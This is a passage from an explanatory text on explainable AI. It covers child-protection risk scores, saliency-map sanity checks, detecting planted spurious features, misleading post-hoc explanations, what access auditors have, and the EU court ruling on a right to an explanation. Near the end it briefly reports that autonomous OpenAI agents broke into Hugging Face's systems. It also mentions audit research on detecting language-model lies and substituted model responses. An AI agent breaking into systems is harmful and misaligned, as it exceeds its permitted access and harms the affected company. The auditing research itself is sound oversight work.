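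Two of the groups consisted of job-seekers, the only participants in any of these studies whom the researchers had recruited as people a system might score, though none had ever received a score. They answered 1.5 questions correctly on average. One gave up on a question, saying "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. Schmude and colleagues attribute these difficulties to the explanations and the atmosphere in these groups, and propose that designers develop such material with the people the decisions affect.

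## Parents and child-protection risk scores

In the United States, anyone who suspects that a parent is abusing or neglecting a child can report it to the local child-protection agency. Employees called screeners then decide whether to investigate. Some agencies give screeners a computer-generated risk score for the family to help them decide. Normally, only the agency's staff see the score.

If screeners dismiss a true report, a child may go on suffering, while a needless investigation can distress a family and damage the parents' job prospects. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites national figures for 2018, when agencies received 4.3 million reports, investigated 56 per cent of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8 per cent of those investigations. About 9 reports in 100 therefore led to a finding.

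### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, according to the county Department of Human Services' web page of the same name. When the hotline receives a report, software gathers the county's records on everyone named in it, which can amount to hundreds of data elements for each person, and turns them into a score. Staff consider the score together with what the caller said and their own experience. They may open an investigation, offer services or do something less intrusive.

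The score does not affect every report, because staff must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). According to an article republished by NCJA, a criminal-justice association, the tool is for reports of neglect, which range from poor hygiene to inadequate housing, and workers can override it. In the same article, the department's director, Erin Dalton, defends the tool, saying that workers would otherwise make around 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information.

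The tool is a form of regression, so it is a readable model rather than a deep network. It is relevant here because it scores parents.

Descriptions of what the score predicts are inconsistent. Allegheny County DHS (2019) described it as the likelihood that a child will later enter foster care, but the current web page describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Officials and courts decide which children enter foster care, so a score trained on their decisions partly reflects which families they tend to separate.

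A score may also have little influence on the decision. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and did not account for the context, and they seldom changed their decision. An explanation of the score may therefore not explain why the agency visited a family.

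### Sibyl, an explanation for screeners

Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score, from 1 to 20. The model was a LASSO regression, which sets many weights to zero during training. It had 461 features, including ages, past reports and court involvement. One of the four researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the team that built the Allegheny tool and was helping to introduce this one, so the study was not an outside evaluation.

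The screeners first reviewed past cases in three teams, with the score but no explanation. They tended to ignore scores that contradicted their own view. One team did not understand the score well enough to use it properly. In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model made its predictions and how much each factor mattered.

The researchers then designed Sibyl, a tool with several kinds of explanation. They tested four of these with 13 screeners and with 12 data or social scientists who had no screening experience. Participants saw seven case descriptions with scores, decided whether to investigate, and named the explanations that had helped. The percentages are shares of all completed case reviews.

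| Explanation | What it contains | Helpful to screeners (73 reviews) | Helpful to others (75 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | SHAP contribution of each factor to this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | New score after the user changes some factors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions | Past cases with the same score, and how many ended in removal | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Factor importance | How much each factor matters to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

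Screeners clearly preferred the case details display because it resembled the lists of "risk factors" and "protective factors" they already use when they discuss a family. They also spend only five to ten minutes on a report, which leaves little time for experiments in the sandbox. Some worried that colleagues would take the sandbox's results as advice or as evidence of what causes harm.

Zytek and colleagues left out a fifth explanation, a display of similar past cases, because screeners feared it would encourage them to judge one family by another's history. A risk model also relies on other families' histories to score each family, though less visibly.

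Even this readable model produced confusing explanations. It had one feature for a child's age in years and others for age groups, such as "less than 1 year old", so a baby's age group could have a large contribution while the age in years had none. SHAP contributions can be added together, so the researchers could merge such rows. If being under one adds 2.5 points and not being between one and three subtracts 0.5, a single row for age can show +2. The researchers also limited the list to ten factors by default and replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

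Rewording could not resolve every problem. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The explanation may well have been faithful to the model. For example, if the agency lacks birth dates mainly for parents it has rarely dealt with, a missing date would be associated with lower predicted risk. The table could show only which factors lowered the score, but the participant wanted to know what made the child safer.

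The study did not measure whether the explanations improved decisions. The case descriptions were real, but software had generated the data about the families, so there were no outcomes to compare the decisions with. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. The non-experts said the score affected their decision a lot or a great deal in 46.4 per cent of their reviews, compared with 15.6 per cent of the screeners' reviews. One non-expert deferred completely to the model because they could not make sense of the case description.

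### What parents and communities asked for

No parents took part in the Sibyl studies. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including employees of child-protection agencies, service providers and families who had dealt with the agencies. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, in large part because they already distrusted the agencies. The research team, which included developers of the Allegheny tool, recommended greater transparency and better communication.

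The workshops give some idea of how a parent might react to a score. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), a set of slides about them, describes an offer of home visits to young mothers. Participants approved of the visits. But they thought it was threatening to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to foster care, and more threatening if the chance was 4 in 5. They opposed any mention of a statistical tool in this context. An agency that printed the score on its letters could frighten parents away from help they would otherwise accept.

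Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use such tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, without involving any agency. Fourteen were parents whom an agency had investigated or otherwise affected, and at least 20 worked in child protection or had studied it; some belonged to both groups. After a ten-minute introduction to risk models, participants discussed them for an hour and then proposed changes.

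Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. The first result is less reliable than it appears because, according to the paper's appendix, 19 participants moved from "neutral" to disagreement between the surveys before and after the workshop. That would mean nobody disagreed beforehand, yet Stapleton and colleagues say the workshops hardly changed people's views. The sample was also unrepresentative, since many of the parents came through an organisation that trains parent advocates.

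Their proposals are more informative than the vote. Participants wanted:

- strict rules on what agencies may use the data and tools for, so that data collected for one purpose do not serve another
- regular evaluation of the tools, especially for racial bias
- more say for affected families in decisions about policy and technology
- no demographic data or postcodes among the inputs
- data on the agency too, such as which worker handled a case and what help the family received.

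Two participants also wanted data that would help parents' advocates check and, if necessary, disprove an agency's claims about a parent. Stapleton and colleagues stress that nobody asked for "greater transparency" as such, which differs from what Brown and colleagues recommended. The two studies may differ less than this suggests, because a parent cannot disprove a claim without first seeing it. But even a parent who receives a clear explanation may have no say over the data or the purpose of the score.

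Sibyl was designed for someone who has ten minutes to make a decision. A list of each factor's contribution to the risk score suits that task, but parents have a different one. One mother whose child had been in foster care expected that parents already fighting an agency would also "have to fight this computer system."

### What "prior referrals: +3" leaves open

Suppose a mother received a row from a table like Sibyl's, reading "prior referrals: +3". A referral is a report to the agency. Suppose also that the model adds one point for each earlier report above the average of one, and that the county has recorded four reports about her. The contribution is then (4 − 1) × 1 = 3 points. The row describes the calculation exactly, but at least three different histories could produce the same 3 points.

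| The four reports (invented) | The mother's objection | Contribution now | If the agency accepts her objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are about her, and investigators confirmed them | None | +3 | – |
| Two are about another woman with the same name | The record is wrong | +3 | +1 |
| A former partner made all four, and investigators confirmed none | Unconfirmed reports should not count | +3 | Unknown until the county retrains the model |

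The second mother needs to see the entries, with their dates, subjects and outcomes. If she knows of only two reports, the value 4 is a better clue than the contribution of +3, because she can compare it with her own memory. Sibyl's table would have shown her the 4, since it listed each factor's value beside its contribution. She then needs someone with the authority to delete the two false entries and run the model again.

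The third mother's record is accurate, so correcting it would not help her. She objects to a rule that applies to everyone, which only the people who chose the features can change. There are serious arguments for and against counting earlier reports. At the national rates for 2018, about 91 in 100 reports ended without a finding, so a count of reports mostly measures how often people have complained. One workshop participant, who ran a private child-protection agency, thought that six earlier cases showed six times the system had failed to help: "It's measuring the system". But an unconfirmed report is not necessarily false. Agencies want these tools partly because children have died after several reports that nobody investigated, and a model that ignored such reports could miss the next child. An attribution shows how much the reports affected the score, but it cannot settle whether they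 should affect it.

Counting every report also lets one mistake lead to another. Agencies record even the reports they decide not to investigate. If the former partner calls a fifth time and the screener dismisses the call, the mother's score will start one point higher when the next report arrives.

Advice on recourse would not help her either. She cannot undo a past report, so prior referrals would have a responsiveness score of zero under the method Cheon and colleagues proposed for loan applicants. An explanation that listed only features a person can change would omit the entry she has most reason to contest.

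Attributions could still save a parent time. If the score uses hundreds of features, she would do better to check the records behind the largest contributions than to correct an entry with zero weight. However, correcting the score does not cancel an investigation, and it may change nothing if the screener acted on the caller's account instead. The parent would also need someone who has seen the corrected record to make a new decision.

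### What families can find out

The county's web page describes the Allegheny tool as still in use and links to several evaluations, but contains nothing on how a parent could obtain a score or correct the data behind it. An Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores. Without the score, they cannot find out whether the tool influenced their case.

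New York City's child-protection agency uses 279 variables to score families, according to *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a critical 2026 article in Defector. One of them is past contact with the agency, even if it led to no finding of abuse or neglect. The city's yearly disclosures do not detail the data behind its algorithms or how caseworkers use them. More agencies may soon adopt such scores. *The Number That Knocks*, a 2026 Project Milk Carton newsletter hostile to the scores, describes a federal programme that offers 6 million dollars for trials of predictive analytics in child protection.

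Some features may count against a parent permanently. HRDAG (2023), a group of statisticians who examined the Allegheny tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, reported a concern that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A parent whose permanent disability is accurately recorded can't change it, and can only object to the use of that information.

This concern may come before a court in a lawsuit that Andrew and Lauren Hackney filed against Allegheny County in 2024. The Hackneys, who both have intellectual disabilities, had taken their baby to a doctor because she would not take her bottle. A medical professional reported them, and a foster family later received legal custody of the child. WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF* reports that on 31 March 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed. The judge did not decide whether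 the family's claims are true, and the defendants are the county and its employees, not the tool's developers. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against what it regards as needless removals, links the case to the algorithm. According to the family's lawyers, a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," a statement that mentions no record they could have checked or disputed.

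## What auditors can find with heatmaps

Parents can dispute the records behind one score, but unlike auditors, they seldom see enough cases to judge the system that produced it. Suppose a hospital hires an auditor to examine a network that estimates a child's stage of bone growth from a hand X-ray. The supplier provides a heatmap with every estimate, and the heatmaps highlight the finger joints and the wrist, where a radiologist would also look. This is reassuring only if heatmaps from a useless network would look different.

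### Heatmaps from a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. If a method explains what a network has learned, its map should change a great deal when that learning is removed. They computed an image's heatmap with a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. They then randomised the next layer down, and continued until nothing the network had learned was left. They also randomised a single layer while keeping the others intact.

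In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled a 3, and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of these labels. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on its way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. For one hand X-ray, its map for a trained bone-age network was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a network with completely random weights. The hospital's auditor could learn nothing about the network from such a map, which looks similar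 to the output of software that only detects edges in a picture.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. In one series of maps, a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps also remained similar by two measures of visual structure and by the rank correlation of the attributions when the researchers ignored their signs. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

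The attribution formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline. For example, if a network only adds up the weighted pixels of a four-pixel picture and the baseline is black, each pixel's attribution is its brightness times its weight. A black pixel therefore gets zero attribution, whatever its weight.

| Pixel (invented figures) | Brightness | Trained weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
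|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.06 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The sizes of the two sets of weights have a rank correlation of zero. But both sets of attributions are large for bright pixels and tiny or zero for dark ones, so their sizes have a rank correlation of 0.8. It drops to 0.2 when the signs are included. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution therefore mostly shows the picture.

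Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the heatmaps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones. Completeness does not prevent this mistake, because the attributions of a random network also add up to the change in its output. The software also usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so nobody can read the total from the colours.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out the multiplication. On photographs, the resulting maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the usual maps still followed the outlines of the picture. Leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity to the original map. The samples were small (one picture examined in detail and averages over ten), but the result fits the explanation. Without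 the multiplication, however, the method loses completeness.

The result was different for a BERT network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its word maps changed as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer, with or without the multiplication. They attribute this to positive and negative values cancelling out within each word, as the values for "cold" did in the library essay.

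### The choice of pictures matters too

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the randomisation test even when its maps are right. In the usual collection of handwritten digits, each picture contains one digit on a plain background. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too, since there is nothing else in the picture. Similar maps from the two networks are therefore not evidence against the method.

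They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on different parts of the picture than an untrained one would. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they put a rectangle or an empty circle next to some digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the correct answer. In all these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation differed clearly between trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the maps also highlighted the correct one.

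Yona and Greenfeld present these results mainly as example pictures and did not test integrated gradients. Their objection is still convincing, and it applies to the hand X-ray, which also shows one object on a dark background. It weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation altogether, but it does little to help the hospital's auditor, who has to judge maps of hands. Even if the method works on pictures of espressos and baboons, a map of a hand is no evidence that the trained network has learned anything if a random network produces the same map.

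Yona and Greenfeld think the randomisation test may be too weak to rank methods. It is most useful as a quick check on the network being examined. To run it, the auditor needs permission to alter a copy of the weights.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Suppose the bone-age heatmaps pass, and the auditor now looks for spurious features. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers found a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that had taken the X-ray. An auditor can test for this if they already suspect the scanner, but otherwise they have to notice something odd in the explanations.

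To compare these two situations, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They altered the training pictures of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hands) by adding a hospital's tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes or blurring the background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to pictures that had lacked it and that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these switched to the altered class, they counted the network as faulty. In the sound networks they trained for comparison, fewer than 10 per cent switched.

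They tried four kinds of heatmap, including integrated gradients, and scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map with all its colour on the planted signal. On this scale, they consider 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the scores for integrated gradients when the picture contained the signal:

| Network and signal | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
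| Faulty network, tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound network, tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Faulty network, blur | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The first row suggests that an auditor who suspects the tag, and looks at pictures that have one, can often see it in the maps. But the networks in the second row ignored the tag, and their maps for dogs resembled the ideal almost as closely, so a coloured tag did not distinguish a faulty network from a sound one. Plain gradients did even worse there, scoring 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one, so the multiplication by brightness cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both maps. The blur was hard to find even for someone who knew about it.

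The researchers imitated an auditor who suspects nothing by comparing the maps from faulty and sound networks on pictures without the signal. They conclude that the maps did not reveal the tag or the stripes, although their figures are harder to interpret. For integrated gradients and the tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own standard, so the maps did differ. But maps from two sound networks might differ as much, and an auditor normally has no sound network for comparison. Even if a map looked unusual, nothing in it would point to a tag that was not in the picture.

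Concept methods had a similar limit. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps, and it detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested these as concepts. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. ACE discovers concepts automatically, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures the researchers tried and failed on the stripes and the blur.

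The third kind of explanation ranked the training pictures by their influence on the output for a new picture. If the new picture had a tag, many of the top-ranked pictures for a faulty network had one too. To discover this, an auditor would have to choose a picture with a tag and then notice what the results had in common. A common quality measure, the number of top-ranked pictures that belong to the correct class, was misleading because it was higher for the faulty networks.

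### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or only the network's predictions. The table gives the median recommendations.

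| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that saw TCAV scores and a warning gave the faulty network a median rating below 3. The other figures are less bleak than the paper's title. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the faulty network a median of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. A hesitant auditor might usefully ask for more tests. But a median of 3 is not a rejection, and influential pictures made people equally hesitant about the sound network.

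Other findings are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explainer when the signal is unknown, and concludes that some explanations may be effective. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, participants rated how much a model's prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Some explanations helped them considerably, including those made by deleting a word and measuring how the output changes. However, the participants knew which bias to look for, so the result supports using explanations to confirm a suspicion.

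The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues already gave reason to doubt that attributions alone can show whether a model uses a feature. In the experiments with planted faults, whenever the researchers knew about a signal, the most decisive evidence came from the check they had used to confirm that a network was faulty. The hospital's auditor could likewise paste a tag onto a hundred X-rays and count how many estimates change. A heatmap might give someone the idea to test the tag, as might a conversation with the technician who labels the X-rays.

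### When the provider chooses the explanation

So far, everyone involved has wanted to find the fault. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context and gives debugging and scientific research as examples. In an adversarial context, the person who receives the explanation may use it against the provider. A bank that has refused a loan, for instance, has no incentive to give the customer grounds for a complaint. We also tend to trust people whose explanations have repeatedly proved right, but a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

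Bordt and colleagues argue that a dishonest provider of post-hoc explanations runs little risk of contradicting the facts, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The provider chooses the explainer and its settings, and explainers often disagree, as they did about the online students. Even one method can give many explanations for the same decision. With a common type of model and 20 features about each borrower, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person.

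The provider also chooses the model, which can affect the explanation. On a set of diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In another experiment, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a different type of model. SHAP explanations of a breast tumour classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, a result similar to those seen in the randomisation tests.

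Finally, SHAP and some other methods compare a person with reference data, which someone has to choose. Suppose a school's risk score is 20 points for living in the North district plus 1 point for each day absent. A girl from North who missed 20 days scores 40. Half the school's pupils live in North, and the average pupil in either district misses 10 days.

| Reference pupils (invented figures) | Their average score | Points for district | Points for absences |
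|---|---|---|---|
| Whole school | 20 | +10 | +10 |
| North only | 30 | 0 | +10 |

Both rows are correct and add up to the girl's score. The school could defend the second row as a fair comparison with her neighbours. But a letter based on that row would list absences as the only reason, although her address accounts for half of her 40 points. Her parents could not discover this from the letter, nor could an auditor from a thousand such letters.

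Providers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Bordt and colleagues stress that their argument does not require this, because providers can influence explanations enough through an honest-looking choice among standard methods.

### Fixed methods and direct tests

A regulator could remove some of these choices by prescribing the explainer, the settings and the reference data before anyone sees the results. Explanations from different schools would then be comparable, and a school could not switch to the North-only row after a complaint. This would be an improvement, though the prescribed row would be no more correct than the other. The school would still choose its model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object to a network's design or settings if it performs well on the provider's data.

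Günther and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, also want the developer to promise that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. An auditor would then have to check that promise, and could not do so with the explanations alone.

Bordt and colleagues go further and advise auditors to ignore the provider's explanations. An auditor needs to run the model on records they choose just to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, and an auditor who can do that can test the model directly. For the girl from North, this takes one query. If only her address is changed to the South district, her score is 20.

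The auditor can also compare whole groups without using gradients or weights, given enough records. If the school writes to 30 per cent of the pupils from North and 15 per cent of those from South, the gap is 15 percentage points. With 50 records from each district, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 15 plus or minus 16 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 500 from each, the interval narrows to plus or minus 5 points.

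Pupils in North might really miss more school, so a gap between groups does not prove that the district raises the scores. The model may also use the district even when groups receive letters at equal rates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a model can have fair outcomes and unfair procedures, or the reverse, so tests of one can't replace tests of the other. It also warns that a system may pass every audit based on post-hoc explanations and still be profoundly unfair.

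If a model has 400 features, an auditor cannot try every combination, but attributions can help them choose where to start, as they did for the developers who found the odd influence of the word "charles". The advice to ignore explanations is too strong in this respect. The auditor should choose the method and the reference data, then test what the attributions suggest by changing the input. Bordt and colleagues themselves accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, provided that the examiner designs them.

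### What each level of access allows

Auditing researchers usually distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs to a system and sees its outputs, from white-box access to its weights, activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

| The auditor has | Possible findings | What remains hidden |
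|---|---|---|
| Only the provider's explanations | Contradictions between explanations, or with a person's records | Whether the explanations describe the model |
| Queries as well | Effects of a suspected tag or district, gaps between groups | Features nobody thinks to test |
| Weights as well | Whether heatmaps survive randomisation, the auditor's own attributions and concept scores | How a fault got into the model |
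| Training data and documents as well | A tag that appears on the X-rays of one class only, the effect of retraining without it | Faults that neither the records nor any test brings to light |

The method in the last row gives auditors the best chance of finding a tag they don't suspect. Someone who looks through the pre-puberty X-rays may notice that they all have the tag, whereas a heatmap of an untagged hand cannot show it. Looking through the X-rays also takes time, and a blurred background or an unusual scanner would be easier to miss than a tag.

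*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and lets an auditor try cases that have not yet occurred. The paper on outside-the-box access argues that this minimum is too low for rigorous work. It also argues that auditors should publish what access they had, because a clean result from queries alone means less than one from a full inspection.

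In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits to measure what an auditor gains from access, queries and computing capacity. A small network acted as the auditor and examined other models with varying amounts of each. More queries and capacity helped more than access to the inside of the model when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups. Access to the internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. Most of the benefit in detecting lies by language models came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see. More access did not always help with types of lie that were absent from the auditor's training.

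The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers, so the amounts may not carry over to a hospital's network. But the pattern agrees with the school example, in which 450 more records from each district would have helped the auditor more than access to the weights. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate on this basis. A company that refuses to reveal its weights might offer more queries instead. That would be a reasonable exchange if the auditor is testing for group differences, but a poor one if the auditor suspects that the company is not reporting the model's real answers.

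Auditors' access in 2025 and 2026 depends mostly on who they work for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff as the professional standard for internal auditors, but warns that letting more people handle the weights of the most capable models creates security risks. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers can often only query a model, and competition is making companies more secretive. The same paper describes some benefit in the division between insiders and outsiders, because outsiders and users notice behaviour in everyday use that may not occur in a company's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out what outside auditors of leading AI companies may need, including protected access to weights, summaries of the training data, earlier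 test results, interviews with staff, and complaints from researchers and civil society.

One investigation in 2026 fell well short of that list. After autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

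A school authority or hospital may be in a better position than those researchers, because it can make access a condition of buying the software. The contract could guarantee unlimited test queries, a copy of the network for randomisation tests and a supervised look at the training data. These are much easier to obtain before signing than after a family has complained.

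## The right to an explanation after a refused phone contract

A school authority can require access to the model in its contract with a supplier, but a family has no such contract. In the European Union, a family's claim to an explanation rests mainly on data-protection law. In a dispute over a phone contract for 10 euros a month, the EU's highest court set out what such an explanation must contain.

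### A score that contradicted the refusal

A mobile operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more than it already had. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 the court ruled against the agency, finding that CK could not understand from this how the agency had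 arrived at the score.

That ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing new. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed CK's own data (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

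The Vienna court had good reason to want the agency's explanation checked. The information CK received, including the score, indicated that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. If so, the explanation was unfaithful, because it described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

### What the Court required

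The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025. It held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. (In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. This is why the duty fell on the agency.)

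The Court derived the content of the explanation from its main purpose, which is to let people contest the decision. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. It has to explain the calculation even if it is complicated.

Handing over only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. This does not forbid the agency from attaching a formula to its explanation.

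In a passage important for explanation methods, the Court also says that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court leaves that assessment to the national judges. It does not make such information compulsory or name counterfactual explanations, SHAP or any other method.

As for the two conflicting assessments, CK can use her general right of access to obtain the profile the agency produced for the phone company. If that profile differs from the result she received, the explanation should include the reasons for the difference.

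If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

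CK therefore has a right to a true explanation but no automatic right to everything she would need to verify it, such as the other customers' scores. This is a weakness in a dispute where the two sides have opposing interests. She was lucky, in a way, that her explanation openly contradicted the refusal, because a false explanation that fitted it might never have aroused suspicion.

### Three explanations for the same refusal

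Suppose the agency adds up points for three items, each worth up to 22, and the phone company requires a total of 50. These figures are invented because the judgment does not include the agency's formula.

| Item | CK's points | Average customer's points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Address | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Time at address | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| Total | 40 | 58 | −18 |

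It would be fair to describe this score as "equal weighting", because every item has the same maximum. But CK could not learn from that description that she lost the most points for her age.

The last column is the attribution list that SHAP would produce with the average customer as the reference. It does well on the Court's requirement to identify the data the agency used, provided the agency does not cut the list to the top one or two items. The numbers are harder to defend as an intelligible explanation. To see whether age decided the outcome, CK would also need the average customer's points, her own total and the threshold. Those figures would be enough for this simple score, but not for a deep network, because of the impossibility theorem for attributions.

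A counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had been over 30, you would have got the contract," most closely matches the Court's remark about different data. But this example leaves out address and time at address, which the agency also used. The Court referred to the extent to which a variation would have changed the result, so an explanation seems to need more than the single nearest counterfactual.

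 A short list of reruns would suit that wording better:

- over 30, everything else the same: 50 points, contract
- an address with the maximum points: 50 points, contract
- the longest time at her address: 44 points, refusal

The first line lists nothing CK could change to get the contract, but she could use it to object that a company should not refuse her a 10-euro contract because of her age.

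A concept score is the weakest of the three. A TCAV score of 0.8 for "unsettled life" would describe refused customers as a group, so CK could not learn from it which of her data the agency had used.

On this reading, a letter that meets the standard would be accurate, list all the data used, describe the procedure in a few plain sentences and include the reruns. This is an inference from the judgment, as the Court did not approve such a template.

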